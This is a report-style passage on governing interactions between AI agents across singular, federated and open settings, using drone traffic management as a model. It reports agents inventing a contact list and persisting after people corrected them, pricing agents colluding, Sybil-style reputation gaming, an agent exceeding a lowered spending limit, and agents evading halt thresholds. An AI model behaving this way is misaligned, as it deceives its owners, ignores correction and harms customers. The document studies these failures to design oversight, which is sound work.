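### Three tiers of shared governance

Reid and colleagues address that question for software agents in their August 2026 report for the Australian government. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

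Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. The agents can still mislead one another. In a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

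The organisation could apply every control that Reid and colleagues suggest for this failure. It could make agents hand over information in a fixed format, use different models, appoint an agent to keep the group on its task, or restore an earlier saved state. But an organisation can easily misjudge which tier it is in. For example, if a customer sends an agent to a help desk built for people, the help desk's owner no longer governs every agent in the conversation.

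Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents subject to a common agreement or a platform's terms. For example, an online marketplace may forbid sellers to fix prices, but the sellers' agents may still collude without any agreement to do so. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms had no way to communicate with one another and did not use language models.

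Here the controls belong to different parties. Each seller can read its own agent's reasoning for signs of collusion, but has little reason to look because it profits from the higher price. The agreement therefore has to require every seller to check. The marketplace can compare all the prices and suspend agents whose prices rise together, but this could punish honest sellers, because a rise in the wholesale price would raise everyone's prices at once. The marketplace may also profit from high prices if it takes a percentage of each sale.

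In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and share no rules unless their owners adopt some. This leaves room for Sybil attacks, in which one agent registers many identities and has them praise one another, so that a stranger checking its reputation sees what look like many satisfied customers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about one for every 88. A reputation system that counts endorsements without checking who owns the endorsers would be easy to fool, although owning many agents is not in itself an attack.

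An identity service could prevent most of this by giving each person one basic credential and linking all of that person's agents to it, but no company can make strangers use such a service. A company can limit what its own agent can do, which makes the agent safer but less useful, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

These tiers resemble but do not exactly match the four types of system of systems, which differ in how much central authority they have.

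| Tier | What binds the agents | Nearest type | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation's orders | Directed | With one owner and one management, it is usually a single system by Maier's test |
| Federated | An agreement or a platform's terms | Acknowledged or collaborative | Rivals in a marketplace obey binding rules without sharing a purpose |
| Open | Nothing, or voluntary standards | Virtual | Agents that adopt common standards form a collaborative group among strangers |

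The four types describe a whole system, but the tiers describe each interaction, so a purchasing agent could pass through all three tiers in a few minutes by consulting a colleague's agent, bidding in a marketplace and then following a supplier's link to an unknown website. The tiers also fit city traffic poorly, because state law binds every robotaxi fleet but the fleets need not have agreements with one another. Reid and colleagues leave open how the law applies to agents, so their tiers cover what owners can arrange among themselves better than what a government can order.

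### Finding out who caused a failure

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that come under strain when agents interact: authorisation, oversight, evaluation and attribution.

Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts only with its owner's permission. In one example, a buyer mistakenly allows its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the same company, a manager could cancel the order, but a seller at another company may already have shipped the goods.

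Oversight means that people can follow what the agents do and step in. When a system has several owners, each can watch only its own agents and may miss a pattern that spans them all. Evaluation, which establishes whether the whole system is fit for use, has the same problem because no participant can examine the others' agents. Reid and colleagues propose that the common agreement require joint tests.

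Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and the people responsible for those agents. It can fail because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or because there was no decisive step. Attribution is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. For example, a buyer's agent orders coffee, giving the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Each company's log would show that its agent handled the order correctly. The companies can use the logs to settle the dispute only if they had agreed beforehand on the date format and the unit of quantity.

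Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would add cryptographically signed records of its own agents' actions. The signature prevents the company from changing its account later, though it does not prove that the account is true. The log also needs a common identity system, since an entry is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes.

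Even with a perfect log, investigators may find no one at fault. The log for the two charging programs that destabilised a power line would show each program correcting the load as its makers intended. Reid and colleagues accept that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participants together. They suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, which in practice means naming a hazard owner. Accountability then does not depend on finding someone at fault.

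### Drone traffic management

Some delivery companies already share the sky under an arrangement much like federated governance. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised two companies, Zipline and Wing, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, beyond their pilots' sight. In this arrangement, the industry manages the airspace and the FAA oversees safety, according to FAA (2024). The companies' software exchanges flight plans under a standard from ASTM, a standards organisation. Suppose that one company plans to cross a park at a height of 60 to 80 metres between 14:00 and 14:03, and another plans to cross it at 70 metres at 14:02. The software resolves the conflict as follows:

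1. The first company's software describes its flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and registers them.
2. Before registering its own flight, the second company's software consults a shared directory to find out who else has plans in the area, and obtains the details from them.
3. It finds that the two plans overlap in both space and time, so it delays its drone until after 14:03 or chooses a different height.
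4. It registers the new plan. The directory accepts this only if the software has the latest version of every other plan nearby. Otherwise the software has to check again.

The final check prevents the kind of error that caused the AWS outage, where a program confirmed at the start that its plan was current, then applied it after a newer plan had replaced it. No company has to reveal how its drones fly or how it chooses its routes.

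In June 2025, the operators Flytrex and Wing said the system was handling thousands of flights a month with no airspace conflicts, Unmanned Airspace reported. This is the operators' own account, and it covers only the companies that exchange flight plans. The software cannot keep a drone apart from an aircraft whose pilot has not registered a plan. Keeping planned routes apart also does not guarantee enough landing places when a storm forces every drone to land at once.

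The FAA currently approves the providers of this software without a full certification scheme. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* explains that the agency has started issuing letters of acceptance to providers in the industry consortium. Autonomy Global's *Approving UTM Services* describes the FAA's Near-Term Approval Process as a risk-based evaluation. Operators who use an approved service can cite it to support a request for an exemption from the ordinary flight rules. The FAA also envisages a "historical query" that would give it access to the providers' data, according to its slides for *Listening Session Industry*. This would help with attribution because investigators would not have to ask each company for its version of events.

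A proposed US rule would replace these case-by-case approvals. Part 108 of the rule covers flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 146 would require data service providers to obtain FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Operators could provide their own data services if they went through the same approval process, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 3 December 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December.

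Binding EU rules on drone traffic have applied since January 2023. Member states can designate "U-space airspace", where drones may fly only with the support of approved digital services, according to the regulation published by EUR-Lex (2026). If two flight requests conflict and have the same priority, the earlier one takes precedence. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, each member state should make common information available to operators without discrimination, and may appoint a single provider to do so. Companies need a certificate to sell U-space services, but can then work in any U-space airspace in the EU, according to EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?*.

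The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued its first certificate for a U-space service provider in May 2025, to ANRA Technologies. The evaluation took nearly two years, according to RotorHub's *EASA issues first U-space service provider certification to ANRA Technologies*. Europe's rules had been binding for more than two years by then, whereas companies near Dallas began sharing airspace before the United States had proposed its rule. The American approach produced experience sooner, but it leaves the companies relying on approvals that a final rule may change.

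Drone traffic is easier to coordinate than most groups of AI agents. A flight plan is a short list of places and times, so a program can compare two of them. Aviation authorities also control access to the sky, so they can make participation a condition of flying. Nobody has that power over every agent on the internet, and agents' intentions are harder for a program to compare.

### Proposals for agents on the open internet

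Identity systems for agents mainly lack institutions. Reid and colleagues write that the technical standards for checking an agent's credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this to secure websites before the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Cancelling a credential is harder, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which does not suit an agent that runs for months.

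Card networks have begun to identify agents, but only for payments. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop and the banks see when an agent has bought something with a customer's card. This helps to trace the payment, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave or whether many other agents are about to place the same order.

Incident reporting would help owners learn from one another's failures. Reid and colleagues point out that the main public databases record harms only after they become public, and that companies are reluctant to report because they fear for their reputations. The databases therefore miss many smaller failures that companies find internally. Aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance. Since 1976, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers and published them with the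 names removed. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An equivalent for AI agents would need a trusted collector and a comparable promise from regulators.

A market operator could also limit agents' use of a shared resource by setting quotas or a price. It could slow agents down by imposing a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, or a cooling-off period before a sale becomes final. In the server purchase, a day's delay would probably have given the buyer time to notice that the price exceeded the new limit. These measures work only in markets that have an operator, and agents can move to another market if the delay costs them money.

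Stopping a failure that has already spread across several platforms would be harder still. The platforms would have to halt together, and Reid and colleagues found no forum in which their operators could arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering a halt. Customers may sue an operator for interrupting trading even if the halt prevented a crash, since they would never have seen the crash.

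### Where the authority should lie

The case for a central safety authority is strongest when everyone must follow the same rule. Before the Überlingen collision, two airlines could not have settled between themselves whether pilots should obey the collision avoidance device or the controller, because a third airline's crew might have followed the opposite rule. A central authority can also gather information from every owner and act on behalf of people who have no contract with any of them.

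The main objection is that owners lose their independence, which has practical as well as commercial value. An authority that decides when each fleet may drive needs to understand every fleet's technology, and the owners will usually understand it better. Independent owners also make different mistakes, but if they all follow one wrong central order, they all fail together. The authority can instead have a narrower power, as in California, where new rules let officials clear robotaxis from an emergency zone without taking over the rest of the fleet.

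Supporters of contracts and liability would leave decisions with the owners. The two charging companies know their own software and could agree in a few weeks on how to share their power line's limited capacity. If one later updates its program, they can change the agreement without waiting for a legislature. Liability gives each company a reason to keep the agreement, and an insurer might charge less to companies that do.

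But people outside a contract are not bound by it and have no say in it. The helicopter's patients have no say in how the drone companies share the landing fields, and customers in a marketplace suffer from collusion that benefits every seller. An injured outsider may be able to sue, but must usually show who caused the harm, which is difficult when each company acted reasonably. A court could hold all the companies jointly liable, which would compensate the victim but might make a careful company pay for harm that another company's carelessness caused.

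Public rules can also shift risk to outsiders. Under the proposed Part 108, pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in certain busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The pilots may not get the provisions changed, but they had a chance to object, which a private contract between drone companies would not have given them.

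Regulating shared infrastructure lies between these positions. The regulator approves the service through which the systems interact and leaves each company to run its own fleet. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* suggests that Part 146 services could become a new layer of digital infrastructure for autonomous aviation. The regulator has to examine only a few services instead of every drone, and a service can refuse to register a plan that breaks the rules.

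The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The US Congress told the FAA to propose its drone rule by September 2024, and the agency did so on 7 August 2025. ANRA's evaluation took nearly two years, long enough for a developer releasing a new model every eleven weeks to release about nine. McDermid and colleagues see industry guidelines and publicly available specifications as faster ways to keep up with changing systems. A regulator could set the required level of safety in law and let a standards body update the technical details, but it would then have to guard against the largest companies writing the standard to suit themselves.

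Approval can also reduce competition. Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* argues that the cost of complying with the US rules, which are not yet final, will probably push small operators towards large platforms or out of the market. If that happens, more operators will depend on fewer services, and a fault in one service will stop more drones.

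Regulating the infrastructure is probably the best starting point where systems already have to use a common service, as drones near Dallas do. It is much less useful at a road junction, where cars from different companies can block one another without using a common service. There, a public authority needs the power to limit or move the cars in an emergency. Contracts suit hazards that mainly threaten the owners who sign them.

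### What owners may tell one another

All of these arrangements need data that owners may be unwilling or unable to share. A drone's flight plan can reveal where a company's customers live. A robotaxi company's forecast of how many cars it will have in each district on Friday night would help prevent a traffic jam but also help a rival decide where to compete.

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and rivals can break it by exchanging plans about prices or capacity. Calling an agreement a safety measure does not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger the public. That case concerned prices, and a court might well treat a register of shared hazards more leniently. But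 a company's lawyers may still advise against joining one if they cannot tell what the law allows.

Owners can avoid part of the problem by sharing less. A neutral organisation could collect every fleet's forecast and tell each company only whether there is room for its cars. Reid and colleagues also mention cryptographic methods by which an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the banking network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Old or combined figures are usually safer to exchange than current ones, but companies can use them only to see that jams are becoming more common, not to prevent a jam the same night.

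Monitoring can also create risks. To detect collusion, a marketplace has to collect detailed information about each seller's prices and agent's reasoning. If that information leaked, sellers could use it to collude more effectively. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping the thresholds for some automatic halts secret, so that agents do not learn to stay just below them, but this makes it harder for a seller to check whether the marketplace treated it fairly.

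Legislators can reduce the legal doubt. In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. A similar exemption for hazards between autonomous systems could cover near misses, software faults and the number of vehicles a district can hold. It would have to exclude prices and customer lists, and somebody would have to rule on borderline cases such as the Friday-night forecast.
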